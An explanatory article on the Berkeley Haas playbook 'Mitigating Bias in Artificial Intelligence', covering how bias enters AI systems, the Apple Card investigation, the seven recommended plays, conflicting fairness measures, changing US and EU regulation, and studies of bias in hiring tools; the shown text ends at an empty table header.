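# "Mitigating Bias in Artificial Intelligence": the Berkeley Haas playbook for business leaders by Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi

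## What the playbook is and how it explains bias in AI

*Mitigating Bias in Artificial Intelligence: An Equity Fluent Leadership Playbook* is a guide for business leaders by Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi. The Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership (EGAL), part of the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in July 2020. Smith and Rustagi explain why artificial intelligence systems treat some groups worse than others, and they give managers seven recommendations, or "plays". They focus mainly on machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. Companies and governments use such systems to help decide who gets a job interview, who gets credit and which neighbourhoods the police watch.

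EGAL opened in November 2017 under its founding director, Kellie McElhaney. According to her ExpertFile profile, the centre's mission is to educate "equity fluent leaders", people who understand the value of different lived experiences and use their power to remove barriers. The centre also trains executives and produces a series of playbooks, according to Coqual's *Kellie A McElhaney*. Smith, its associate director, came to AI from work on gender equity. Her biography, University of Colorado Boulder's *Genevieve Smith*, lists a degree in international affairs, more than ten years of work on women's economic position, and work with a United Nations panel on the same subject. She and Rustagi interviewed AI specialists for the playbook, including the director of the AI Ethics Lab, according to the lab's *Contribution*.

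EGAL launched the playbook on 16 July 2020 at an event that Smith moderated. India Education Diary's *Building Partnerships to Mitigate Bias in AI* lists the four panelists: Donald Martin Jr., a programme manager at Google; Deborah Raji, a fellow at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI; Katia Walsh, the chief strategy and AI officer of Levi Strauss; and Saniye Gülser Corat, UNESCO's director for gender equality.

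The account below draws on published summaries of the playbook, an article Smith and Rustagi wrote for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (SSIR) in March 2021, and *Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (the examples tracker). The tracker is a public spreadsheet of documented cases from the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender & Leadership that accompanies the playbook. The SSIR article focuses on gender bias, so most of its cases concern women.

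### What counts as biased AI

The definition has two parts. Smith and Rustagi call an AI system biased if its outputs or predictions are incorrect for certain populations, or discriminatory towards certain populations, or both. EGAL's tracker lists the harms that can follow:

- unfair allocation of opportunities, resources or information
- infringement of civil liberties
- danger to people's safety
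- a worse quality of service for some people than for others
- damage to wellbeing, for instance through derogatory or offensive output

Under this definition, whether a system is biased depends on its outputs, regardless of what its developers intended. OECD's *Mitigating Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the playbook in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes AI bias slightly differently, as an unintentional prejudice in data and algorithms. On EGAL's definition, skewed data matter because of the outputs they lead to. The tracker includes two widely used image datasets alongside its AI systems because, EGAL says, research has found the same bias in the outputs of algorithms trained on those images.

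Inaccuracy is the easier part of the definition to test, at least where a right answer exists. Voice recognition that mishears women more often than men is biased in this sense. Discrimination is harder to test because an accurate system can still perpetuate an old injustice, and people disagree about when that amounts to discrimination.

### Where bias enters

Smith and Rustagi start with the people who build the system. They write in SSIR that AI systems are biased "because they are human creations", and the OECD summary likewise gives developers' unnoticed prejudices as the root cause. According to the article, women held only 22% of professional jobs in AI and data science, and these tended to be lower-status jobs. UNESCO made a similar argument in 2019, tracing the gender stereotypes in voice assistants to the gender imbalance of technical teams. The 22% figure is good evidence of the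 imbalance, but it doesn't link any particular faulty output to the make-up of a team. The effects of the later steps are easier to trace.

The next source of bias is the data. People generate data when they use technology, and some 300 million fewer women than men used the internet on a mobile phone when the article appeared. In low- and middle-income countries, women were 20% less likely than men to own a smartphone. A system trained on phone records will therefore learn more about men.

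People also choose what data to collect, and those choices can leave women out. Smith and Rustagi's main example is medicine, where researchers long treated the male body as the standard and excluded women from trials because they considered women too complex and variable. Another example is city planning, where few datasets record gender, so infrastructure programmes often don't account for women's needs. Even complete, accurate data can reflect past discrimination. Lenders once openly judged applicants by sex and marital status, and by the time they switched to measures that looked more neutral, women had less formal financial history.

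People label each piece of training data with what it is supposed to be, and these labels can be subjective. The article's example is labelling everyone as either male or female. A system that learns from those labels cannot represent anyone who fits neither.

Developers then choose the training data, the examples from which the system will learn. Here Smith and Rustagi cite an already well-known study, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a face is male or female. The error rate reached about 35% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Smith and Rustagi describe the products as facial recognition and blame image sets that lacked diverse faces. But guessing a person's gender is a different task from recognising who the person is, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Face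 Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* points out. Buolamwini and Gebru also tested the products from the outside, so the explanation from training data is a sensible inference, not something they tested directly.

Those error rates are out of date. The companies in the study, IBM, Microsoft and Face++, all released new versions within months, and their errors on darker-skinned women fell sharply. But some classifiers still have the problem. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers on computer-generated faces. Two were least accurate on Black women, with accuracy between 32.5% and 58.5%. The third, FairFace, was at least 95.5% accurate for women of every racial category.

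Face recognition itself has also improved a great deal, but its errors are still uneven. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the error rate in matching two good photographs fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. Yet the ten best systems still wrongly matched two different women about 4.6 times as often as two different men, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Under-representation in training data can cause such false matches, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. Failures to match two photographs of the same person depend much more on the photography, such as under-exposure of dark skin. A dataset can also be unbalanced even if it has the same number of faces from each group. One collection had equal numbers of images from four racial groups, but researchers later noticed that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared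 larger.

Bias can enter through the choice of variables as well as the training data. Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, a variable that stands in for it. The article's example is Gild, which ranked programmers for employers. Gild scored candidates partly on "social data", such as the time they spent sharing and developing code on GitHub. Smith and Rustagi argue that women have less time for this because they do more unpaid care work, and that some women use male identities online to avoid harassment. They conclude that Gild's algorithm systematically ranked women below men.

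That conclusion is stronger than the evidence behind it. Gild did rely on public code. Fortune's *How Gild aims to turn tech hiring on its head* (2012) noted that the software ranked only coders who contributed to open source platforms, which many talented people did not do. Two popular writers, Cathy O'Neil and Caroline Criado Perez, passed on the claim about women, and RSM's *How Algorithms Discriminate Against Women* (2020), a student blog post from the Rotterdam School of Management, quotes both. O'Neil wrote that Gild gave credit for visiting a certain Japanese manga site, and she reasoned that many women would avoid the site if it was mostly male and sexist in tone. Criado Perez called the result a "potential bias" and said it was known only because one of the algorithm's creators had mentioned it. This is a good argument about how a proxy can go wrong, but neither the two writers nor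 the blog post compared the scores that men and women received.

The last way bias enters an AI system is through the outputs of earlier systems, which become training data. Translation software learns from huge amounts of online text, and it has tended to translate "the doctor" into Spanish as male and "the nurse" as female. When people publish these translations online, the next system learns from a slightly more skewed sample. Smith and Rustagi say this loop makes stereotypes worse, but they don't estimate by how much.

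### A credit example and the Apple Card

The article uses credit as an example throughout, including a hypothetical lender that illustrates how both parts of the definition apply. The lender doesn't ask about or consider gender. It grants each customer $1,000 of credit for every year of credit history. Men average 10 years of history and women 6, so the average limits are $10,000 for men and $6,000 for women. Length of credit history has become a proxy for gender.

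Suppose men and women repay equally well when they have the same limit. The rule then meets both parts of the definition. It is incorrect for women because it treats a shorter history as a sign of risk, even though women are no riskier than men. It is also discriminatory in effect because women get $4,000 less on average for the same reliability.

"Repay equally well" could also mean something weaker. The lender may know only that women with $6,000 limits and men with $10,000 limits miss payments at the same rate. It could then argue that its limits are correct because women with more credit would have missed more payments. The lender can't test this against its own records, since few women ever got the higher limit. That leaves the first part of the definition in doubt, though the $4,000 gap remains. This can also start a feedback loop if the lender trains its next model on past limits,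 because the model will learn that women get less credit.

In 2019 Smith and her husband applied for the same credit card. They had the same income, expenses and debt, and her credit score was slightly better, but the company set her limit at almost half of his. Later that year a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit on the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs underwrote, was 20 times his wife's. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Smith and Rustagi present both as examples of AI systems that learned women's lower limits from historical data and reproduced them.

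The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the Apple Card complaints and published its findings in the same month as the article. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of nearly 400,000 New York applicants, which compared applicants while holding other characteristics constant. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department looked for two kinds of discrimination: disparate treatment, in which a lender deliberately uses a characteristic such as sex, and disparate impact, in which a policy that looks neutral produces unequal outcomes. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination of either kind. Banking Dive reported that Goldman Sachs "did not intentionally discriminate", a narrower conclusion than the department's, which also covered disparate impact.

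Goldman Sachs could explain its decision for every person who had complained to the department. Couples who shared their finances still typically had different credit scores, sometimes because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. The department criticized poor service and a lack of openness. Customers could not learn why they had received a particular credit limit, and at first they had to wait six months to appeal.

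So the Apple Card is a poor example of what Smith and Rustagi wanted to show, but the department accepted the mechanism they describe. Its officials wrote that lenders may lawfully consider income, assets and credit history, and that these variables often reflect the country's history of racial and gender discrimination. Lenders also test new models on past lending data, which can perpetuate the effects of that discrimination.

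The invented lender shows how both can be true. A woman with six years of history gets $6,000, and so does a man with six years. A regression that holds length of history constant will find no gap between women and men, because the gap comes entirely from differences in length of history. Lenders are allowed to offer different terms for objective differences in creditworthiness, so the dispute is then about whether years of history measure such a difference. They do not in the first version of the example, but with a real lender someone would have to check.

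### Comparison with NIST's three kinds of bias

Two years after the playbook, NIST published *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) as Special Publication 1270. It divides bias into three kinds, whereas Smith and Rustagi mostly organise it by the steps of building a system. Systemic bias comes from institutional practices that favour some groups over others, and it can occur without conscious prejudice. Statistical and computational bias is systematic error, such as that caused by a sample that does not represent the population. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts people use, alone or in groups, to make judgements and fill in missing information.

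The two accounts fit together fairly well. As Smith and Rustagi describe it, Gender Shades is a case of statistical bias, and Schwartz and colleagues also list feedback loops as statistical bias. But a single step can involve more than one kind of bias. Leaving women out of medical trials is a systemic practice that produces an unrepresentative sample, which is a statistical fault. If a company corrects only the sample and the practice continues, it will have to correct the next sample too.

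NIST also helps clarify the word "discriminatory" by treating the statistical and legal meanings of bias separately. These meanings correspond roughly to the two halves of EGAL's definition. NIST uses disability as an example of how they can differ. An assessment can produce equal average results for disabled and non-disabled applicants and still screen out a particular person who could do the job with a reasonable adjustment.

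The biggest difference is in how they treat what happens after the system produces its output. In their 2021 article, Smith and Rustagi trace bias mainly to how the system is built and to the data that feed back into it. Schwartz and colleagues, in their NIST report, give as much attention to the people who act on the output, who may trust a machine too readily or interpret its results in light of what they already believe. The Federation of American Scientists describes one such case, in which police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault after face recognition software matched him to a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face. They had no corroborating evidence, and he spent 17 months in jail. Better training data might have prevented the match, but the officers could also have declined to act on it. Schwartz and colleagues warn that telling people about such biases is not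 enough to control them, because the biases are usually unconscious.

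## The seven recommendations and the case made to business leaders

Each of the seven plays concerns the teams that build AI systems, the models they build, or the way leaders run the company. The Infosys article *Bias in AI has a real impact on business growth*, which includes an interview with Smith, lists all seven. In it, Smith says that boards of directors have a role in governance. The article doesn't match the other plays to particular jobs, but it is clear who would be responsible for most of them.

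| Group | Play | Who would probably lead it | Source of bias it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | Build diverse, multidisciplinary teams | Executives and hiring managers | Developers' unnoticed prejudices |
| Teams | Promote a culture of ethics and responsibility | Senior leaders and line managers | Problems that staff overlook or have no time to fix |
| Models | Develop datasets responsibly | Heads of data teams | Collection, labelling and choice of data |
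| Models | Set policies for responsible algorithm development | Heads of engineering and product | Proxies, and feedback from earlier outputs |
| Governance and leadership | Establish corporate governance and internal policies on bias | The board and an AI ethics lead | Every step |
| Governance and leadership | Use corporate social responsibility to advance responsible AI | The corporate responsibility department | Gaps in data and expertise outside the company |
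| Governance and leadership | Use the company's voice to change the industry and its regulation | The chief executive and public policy staff | Every step, at other companies too |

In their 2021 article, Smith and Rustagi describe the work in more detail. To build diverse teams, they want leaders to make diversity a priority, change company policies to support it, and have gender experts work alongside developers. Such an expert might have asked whether Gild's "social data" disadvantaged women. A company that buys its AI can similarly ask the seller who built the system, what data they used, and how they developed the algorithm.

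The second play is mostly about time and incentives. Smith told Infosys that leaders should make it easier for staff to pause and consider the ethics of what they are building. For instance, a manager could schedule a bias review before launch and make sure nobody loses a bonus if it delays the launch.

The two plays on models require developers to check the data for missing groups and for accurate records of an unfair past, which are harder to spot. Sometimes the data don't exist and someone has to collect them. SSIR gives the example of Digital Democracy, an organisation that worked with a women's group in Haiti to build a secure system for recording gender-based violence. Local women could track, map and share the data themselves. Smith and Rustagi also want developers to audit their algorithms and involve the people affected in the design, as some makers of cleaner cooking stoves have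 done.

Smith and Rustagi suggest governing AI through an ethics board, a person in charge of AI ethics and a written set of principles. In *The Ethics Of Responsible AI*, a Poets&Quants for Undergrads account of Smith's course at Haas, students discussing Google's AI principles asked whether the principles could be enforced and what happened when they conflicted with business priorities. An ethics board would partly address these doubts if it had the power to delay a launch rather than only advise.

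The play on corporate social responsibility is the vaguest. A company could pay for gender experts to learn about AI, or fund data collection like the project in Haiti. The economic case for the seventh play is clearer. A company that spends money and time on reducing bias may lose business to a competitor that doesn't, and rules that bind both remove that disadvantage.

### Datasheets and model cards

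SSIR recommends two kinds of document, datasheets and model cards, but explains little about them. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote Gender Shades, led the researchers who proposed datasheets in 2018. She and Deborah Raji, who spoke at the playbook's launch, helped write the 2019 paper that introduced model cards.

A datasheet describes a dataset. Gebru and her colleagues took the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet that lists its characteristics and recommended uses. The people who made the dataset answer a standard set of questions:

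- why they made it, and who paid for it
- what it contains, including which groups of people it covers
- how they collected the data, and whether the people in it consented
- how they cleaned and labelled it
- what others should and shouldn't use it for
- who will maintain it

A model card describes a trained model's intended uses, the uses its developers advise against, and its test results. Developers should report the results separately for different groups and for combinations of groups, such as darker-skinned women, because an average can hide a serious failure. For example, a system that is right 99% of the time for nine tenths of the people in a test and 65% of the time for the rest has an overall accuracy of 95.6%.

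For the lender in the credit example, a datasheet could record that men have longer credit histories than women. A model card could show whether the lender underrates reliable women more often than reliable men. But the lender doesn't ask about gender, so it would first have to collect or estimate it. Neither document fixes anything by itself, so someone has to read it and have the authority to hold back the model.

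### Why Smith treats bias as a management problem

Smith told Poets&Quants for Undergrads that business schools tend to see responsible AI as a technical problem with technical solutions. She disagrees because business leaders decide how companies develop and use AI. They set the incentives and the speed to market, and "ethics can require slowing down". An engineer may notice that a training set contains few women but usually can't postpone the launch or hire a specialist.

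Leaders also decide what a system is for. A speaker on Kellogg Insight's *Beware AI's Very Human Biases*, a podcast from Northwestern University's business school, points out that optimising for one thing always means doing worse on others. The people who make that choice may have different incentives from the people who use the product. If a company tells its developers to maximise clicks or profit per loan, better data won't change that goal.

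The playbook also covers the obstacles a manager will meet. According to the OECD summary, these exist within the organisation, the industry and society. The summary doesn't sort them, so the grouping here is approximate. Organisations lack specialist knowledge and accountability. The industry lacks regulation and practical guidance, and it still relies on "black box" algorithms, whose workings people can't readily inspect. Outdated education for data scientists is a problem for society more widely.

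A single company can do something about the first two by training people and making a named manager answerable for each system. It can't write the regulations or redesign university courses, which may be why the playbook recommends that companies also work outside their own organizations.

### The business case

The playbook begins its case to business leaders with a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030. It argues that bias could keep companies from getting the full benefit. But PwC's figure is for AI as a whole and doesn't show how much of that money depends on reducing bias. The forecast also predates ChatGPT by five years, so it is now mainly useful as a record of what business leaders were hearing at the time.

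The next argument is that biased AI can damage a company's reputation. In a 2019 report by DataRobot, a company that sells AI software, 42% of organisations using or producing AI were "very" to "extremely" concerned about the harm that media coverage of biased AI could do to them. Smith also notes that Microsoft warned investors in its 2018 annual report that flawed or biased AI could harm its reputation or expose it to legal liability. This is good evidence that companies were worried but weaker evidence of actual losses, especially since companies routinely list many possible risks in their annual reports.

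In a 2024 survey of executives for a report by the business school IMD, Microsoft and EqualVoice, 71% did not believe their organisation was doing enough about bias in generative AI.

Smith also argues that an ethical approach to AI should help companies recruit and keep staff, because employees increasingly want their companies to behave ethically, and that companies that act early will be ready for coming laws. Jeff Kavanaugh of Infosys adds that, in his institute's research, companies that focus on AI governance considerably outperform the rest. Governance may improve performance, or well-run companies may be better at both.

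### When bias is profitable or hidden

The business case for reducing bias is strongest when the bias is also a business mistake. If women repay as well as men, a lender that gives them lower credit limits is losing good business. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, cites an estimate that financial institutions would take in another $2 billion a year if they gave Black customers the same access to products as white customers. That figure is revenue, not profit, and covers the whole industry. Rouzer's organisation, the National Consumer Law Center, was also helping to sue the government over its lending rules.

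Reducing bias isn't always profitable. A lender can make money by charging more to people who have few other options, and Rouzer writes that some lenders target women with predatory products such as subprime loans. A proxy that predicts missed payments can also raise profits while passing on the effects of past discrimination.

A biased system hurts a company's reputation only if people find out about it. Suppose fixing the system would cost $1 million and a scandal would cost $10 million. On money alone, the fix is worth it only if the chance of a scandal is above 10%. That chance may be low, because people who get a bad result rarely know how the system treated anyone else. Smith could compare her credit limit with her husband's only because they had applied for the same card.

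Smith and Rustagi have a good reply, which is that their plays would change these incentives. Audits make bias visible inside the company, and regulation makes it more expensive. Outside testing can also push companies to act, as Gender Shades did. They also want gender equity and justice to be a primary goal for AI systems, which gives a company a moral reason to fix even a profitable bias. But a manager persuaded only by the business case could reasonably leave a profitable, well-hidden bias alone.

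### Choosing between measures of fairness

A manager who wants a fair system has to decide what "fair" means, and two reasonable definitions often conflict. For a lender, calibration means that among applicants with the same risk score, the same share would default in each group. Equal error rates mean that the lender wrongly refuses the same share of applicants who would repay in each group, and wrongly accepts the same share of those who would default.

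In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a system generally can't satisfy both when the groups have different base rates, that is, when different shares of them would default. Alexandra Chouldechova independently proved a closely related result. Suppose a lender rates applicants as high or low risk and refuses those rated high risk. In both groups, 60% of the high-risk applicants and 10% of the low-risk applicants would default, so the ratings are perfectly calibrated.

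| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would default | 20 | 40 |
| Rated high risk | 20 (12 would default) | 60 (36 would default) |
| Rated low risk | 80 (8 would default) | 40 (4 would default) |
| Good borrowers refused | 8 of 80, or 10% | 24 of 60, or 40% |
| Bad borrowers accepted | 8 of 20, or 40% | 4 of 40, or 10% |

A good borrower in Group B is four times as likely to be refused as a good borrower in Group A, even though the ratings are no less accurate for Group B. More of that group would default, so calibrated ratings put more of its members in the high-risk band, including many good borrowers. The lender could use a different cut-off for each group to even out the refusals, but people with the same score would then get different decisions. Deliberately using sex or race in this way could also be disparate treatment under US law.

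So managers can't avoid the choice by asking engineers to remove all bias. Engineers can remove it by one measure at a time, but the same system may still be biased by the other. This limit also applies to the claim by Sudhanshu Hate, a technology architect at Infosys, that with the right steps a company should catch and eliminate any bias that creeps in.

The conflict disappears, though, if the groups have the same base rate, as in the first version of the credit example, where women and men repay equally well. It would also disappear if the lender could predict perfectly, and better predictions can reduce both kinds of error even when they don't make them equal. The base rates may be wrong if they come from biased records, so a company should check them before accepting the trade-off.

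The best reply is that the proof supports Smith's view of bias as a management problem. No calculation can settle whether it is worse to refuse a reliable borrower or to lend to someone who can't repay. Someone has to weigh the two harms, and it is better for an accountable manager to do that openly than for an engineer to do it by picking a default setting.

### What happened to the expected laws

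The playbook gave "Stay ahead of forthcoming legislation" as one reason to act. More than six years later, that legislation is only partly in place, and US federal agencies have moved in the opposite direction.

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and most of the other rules since August 2026. The rules most relevant to the playbook cover high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and credit. The EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason is a lack of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that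 the EU has only delayed the rules. She thinks they are too burdensome for companies and wanted real changes to them.

Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes it as narrower. The law covers systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important services. Companies must tell people they use such a system. Anyone who gets a bad result can ask for an explanation and correct inaccurate data. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but they exempt many smaller businesses and apply only where a system substantially replaces human judgement.

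Colorado also requires developers to tell their customers about a system's intended uses, its known limits and the kinds of data they trained it on, which is much of what goes into a datasheet or a model card. Enforcement looks fairly gentle. Individuals can't sue under the law, and until 2030 companies have 60 days to correct most violations, according to 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. The state's attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Even so, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks for more time, at least twelve months after the final rules come out. Companies do use their voice on regulation, but not always in the way the seventh play recommends.

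The biggest reversal concerns disparate impact, the legal idea closest to EGAL's definition of bias because it looks at results and not intentions. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and several agencies have since acted on it:

- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, stopped investigating such complaints, according to In Business Madison's *EEOC will no longer investigate complaints based on 'disparate impact liability'*. It is also close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.
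- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed its credit rules from 21 July 2026. It now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact at all. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced on 7 August 2026 that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims. The FTC also agreed to loosen some of the obligations in past settlements, including one with Passport Auto Group.

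Some companies may worry that reducing bias could get them into trouble with regulators. In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat "ideologically motivated distortions" in AI outputs as a deceptive practice. Free Press, a campaign group that opposes the policy, argues in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that the proposal would threaten models that correct for bias.

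A defender of the playbook can fairly answer that the legal risk has shifted more than it has disappeared. Disparate treatment is still illegal. The FTC's *Disparate Impact Policy Statement* leaves other federal, state and local laws in place, and New York looked for disparate impact when it investigated the Apple Card. Two groups sued over the new credit rules on 29 October 2026, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the law. A company that operates in Europe or in several US states therefore still has legal reasons to test its systems for bias, though a lender concerned only about federal regulators has fewer than it had in 2020.

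## The collection of biased systems and what its numbers show

EGAL built its examples tracker so that business leaders could find cases of biased AI close to their own work. The tracker includes only cases of documented bias, usually in a specific AI system. Each entry has a description and links to further information. Users can search by the identity of the people affected, by industry and by type of source, such as a peer-reviewed article or investigative journalism. They can also suggest cases through an online form, and EGAL reviews these before adding any.

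The type of source is worth checking because the evidence behind a case ranges from measured error rates, as in Gender Shades, to a plausible argument, as with Gild.

### The 2021 analysis

In their 2021 article for SSIR, Smith and Rustagi analysed "around 133 biased systems" dating from 1988 onwards. They found gender bias in 59 of them (44.2%), and more than half of those, 34 systems (25.7% of the total), also showed racial bias.

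They then sorted the effects of the gender-biased systems into six types:

| Impact | Share of gender-biased systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quality of service | 70% | Voice recognition that works worse for women |
| Unfair allocation of resources, information and opportunities | 61.5% | Hiring software that gives women's applications lower priority |
| Reinforcement of stereotypes | 28.2% | Translations that make doctors male and nurses female |
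| Danger to physical safety | 18.8% | Some systems in health care, welfare and the car industry |
| Derogatory treatment or erasure of marginalised gender identities | 6.84% | Facial analysis that classes everyone as male or female |
| Health hazards | 3.42% | Skin cancer detection that struggles with melanoma in Black people |

The shares add up to about 189%, so the average system had nearly two of these impacts. The categories overlap. Software that misses a melanoma both endangers health and provides worse service, and Smith and Rustagi don't explain in the article how they classified such cases. The skin cancer example is mainly about race, but they include it because it adds to the risks for Black women, whom the health care industry already serves poorly.

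### Checking the arithmetic

Some percentages in the article don't match its counts. The recalculation below uses only the article's figures and doesn't come from Smith and Rustagi.

Fifty-nine out of 133 is 44.4%, not 44.2%, and 34 out of 133 is 25.6%, not 25.7%. The total is only given as "around 133", but no other total produces the stated percentages either. With 134 systems, for example, the first share would be 44.0%.

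The six impact percentages are odder. Smith and Rustagi present them as shares of the 59 gender-biased systems, but 36 out of 59 is 61.0% and 37 out of 59 is 62.7%, so no whole number of systems gives 61.5%. All six do fit a base of 117:

- 82 out of 117 is 70.1%, which rounds to the printed 70%
- 72 out of 117 is 61.5%
- 33 out of 117 is 28.2%
- 22 out of 117 is 18.8%
- 8 out of 117 is 6.84%
- 4 out of 117 is 3.42%

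117 is also the smallest base that can produce 3.42%.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Smith and Rustagi calculated the percentages from a different list, possibly one with about twice as many entries. If 117 gender-biased entries made up 44.2% of the list, it had 265 entries, and 25.7% of those is 68. Halving 265, 117 and 68 gives 132.5, 58.5 and 34, which round to the three counts in the article. Perhaps many systems took up two rows in a spreadsheet, but that is a guess. The mismatch makes little practical difference, because the nearest possible shares of 59 are all within one percentage point of the printed ones.

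### How the 44% figure lost its condition

A much bigger problem is how other people have used the 44%. Smith and Rustagi counted only systems in which someone had already reported bias, so the figure is the share of known biased systems whose bias involved gender. No one can work out from it how many AI systems have gender bias. The 59 cases would be 5.9% of all AI systems if the world had 1,000 and 0.059% if it had 100,000, but the tracker's figure would be 44% in both cases.

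The true rate could also be much higher than the known cases suggest, because nobody has tested most systems for bias. Even the other 74 systems in the analysis may have gender bias that nobody has looked for. The mix of cases also depends on what outsiders can test. Anyone can play men's and women's voices to a speech recogniser, but a bank's credit model is much harder to examine.

UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, wrote in an explainer dated 28 June 2024 that the Berkeley centre "analysed 133 AI systems across different industries" and that "about 44 per cent of them showed gender bias". The only important word missing is "biased" before "systems", but without it, a breakdown of systems already known to be biased reads like a failure rate for AI systems in general. ReliefWeb republished the explainer, with the same sentence, as *Artificial Intelligence and gender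 equality*.

In June 2026, UN Women's *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* repeated the number in its opening, this time without naming the study. It then called bias "a pattern documented across systems at scale". Carmo (2026), in the UN News article *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*, introduced the number with "Evidence suggests the problem is widespread". Down To Earth's *UN Women warns AI is reinforcing gender bias and online abuse* also repeated it. All three pieces discuss generative AI, but the study was published more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

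Donzel (2026) departs furthest from the original in *44% of AIs contain gender bias*, an article for the magazine EVE. The title applies the figure to AI in general. Donzel also calls the five-year-old study "recent" and writes that 44% of the sample "exhibited sexist stereotypes". But Smith and Rustagi found that only 28.2% of the gender-biased systems, or about one in eight of all the systems they analysed, reinforced stereotypes.

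Smith and Rustagi stated the condition clearly in their article, so the misquotation isn't their fault, though they did encourage the broader reading a little. *When Good Algorithms Go Sexist* (2021), their short notice about the article for the Women's Forum, calls gender bias in AI systems "pervasive". That may be true, but a collection of known cases can't show it.

### What a collection of cases is good for

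A single well-documented case is enough to show that a particular failure can happen, which helps a manager who assumes software is neutral or doesn't know what to test for. Someone buying voice recognition for a car company could look up the car industry in the tracker, find that such systems have misheard women, and ask the seller for error rates by gender.

Cases such as the translation one can also show how a failure came about, which a percentage can't. A large collection makes it easier to notice the same mistake in different industries.

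A manager can't tell from the number of cases which risks are most likely. An industry with few entries may have fair systems, or it may keep its data private. The tracker also counts cases rather than people, so a product with millions of users and one with a few hundred could each count once.

### How to find out how common bias is

To estimate how common bias is, researchers would need a list of every system of one kind, such as those that screen job applicants in one country. They would have to decide how big a difference counts as bias before testing all the systems, or a random sample, in the same way. They would then have to report the systems that passed as well as those that failed.

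In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) did something close to this for one company, pymetrics. Job applicants played pymetrics' online games, which measure traits such as altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who played like the employees. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

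Bommasani and colleagues tested each position using the US "four-fifths rule". A position failed if the model recommended one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most-recommended group and the difference was statistically significant. After a correction for the large number of tests, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.62%) failed for Black applicants, compared with 5.3% for Asian applicants and 0.5% for white applicants. The totals include positions that passed, so these percentages are failure rates, unlike the tracker's 44%.

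The rate depends on what researchers count. The positions that failed for Black applicants received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, so the problem affected many more people than the 10.62% rate suggests. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) describes this as 26% of Black *applicants*, which is the same kind of error as UN Women's, but smaller. In fact, 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.

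Pooling all the positions would have hidden the problem. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers had pooled the data this way and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

The study covers only one vendor, and about 60% of applicants had no race on record. Extending it to AI hiring in general would take similar access to many other companies. Bommasani told Stanford University that without new policy, more research of this kind is very unlikely because "there's just not really any way to get data".

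### Measuring bias in newer models

Researchers can test language models without a company's records by inventing applicants. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, took about 6,000 real US job postings and wrote pairs of candidate profiles with the same education and work history but different names. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. To test for gender bias, they gave each of 13 models 48,048 pairs of one man and one woman.

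Only the pairs with different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. The difference is 923 pairs, so men had an advantage of 1.92 percentage points. Most of the newer models favoured women, and several also favoured candidates with distinctively Black names over those with distinctively white names:

| Model | Released | Gender gap, in percentage points | Race gap, in percentage points |
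|---|---|---|---|
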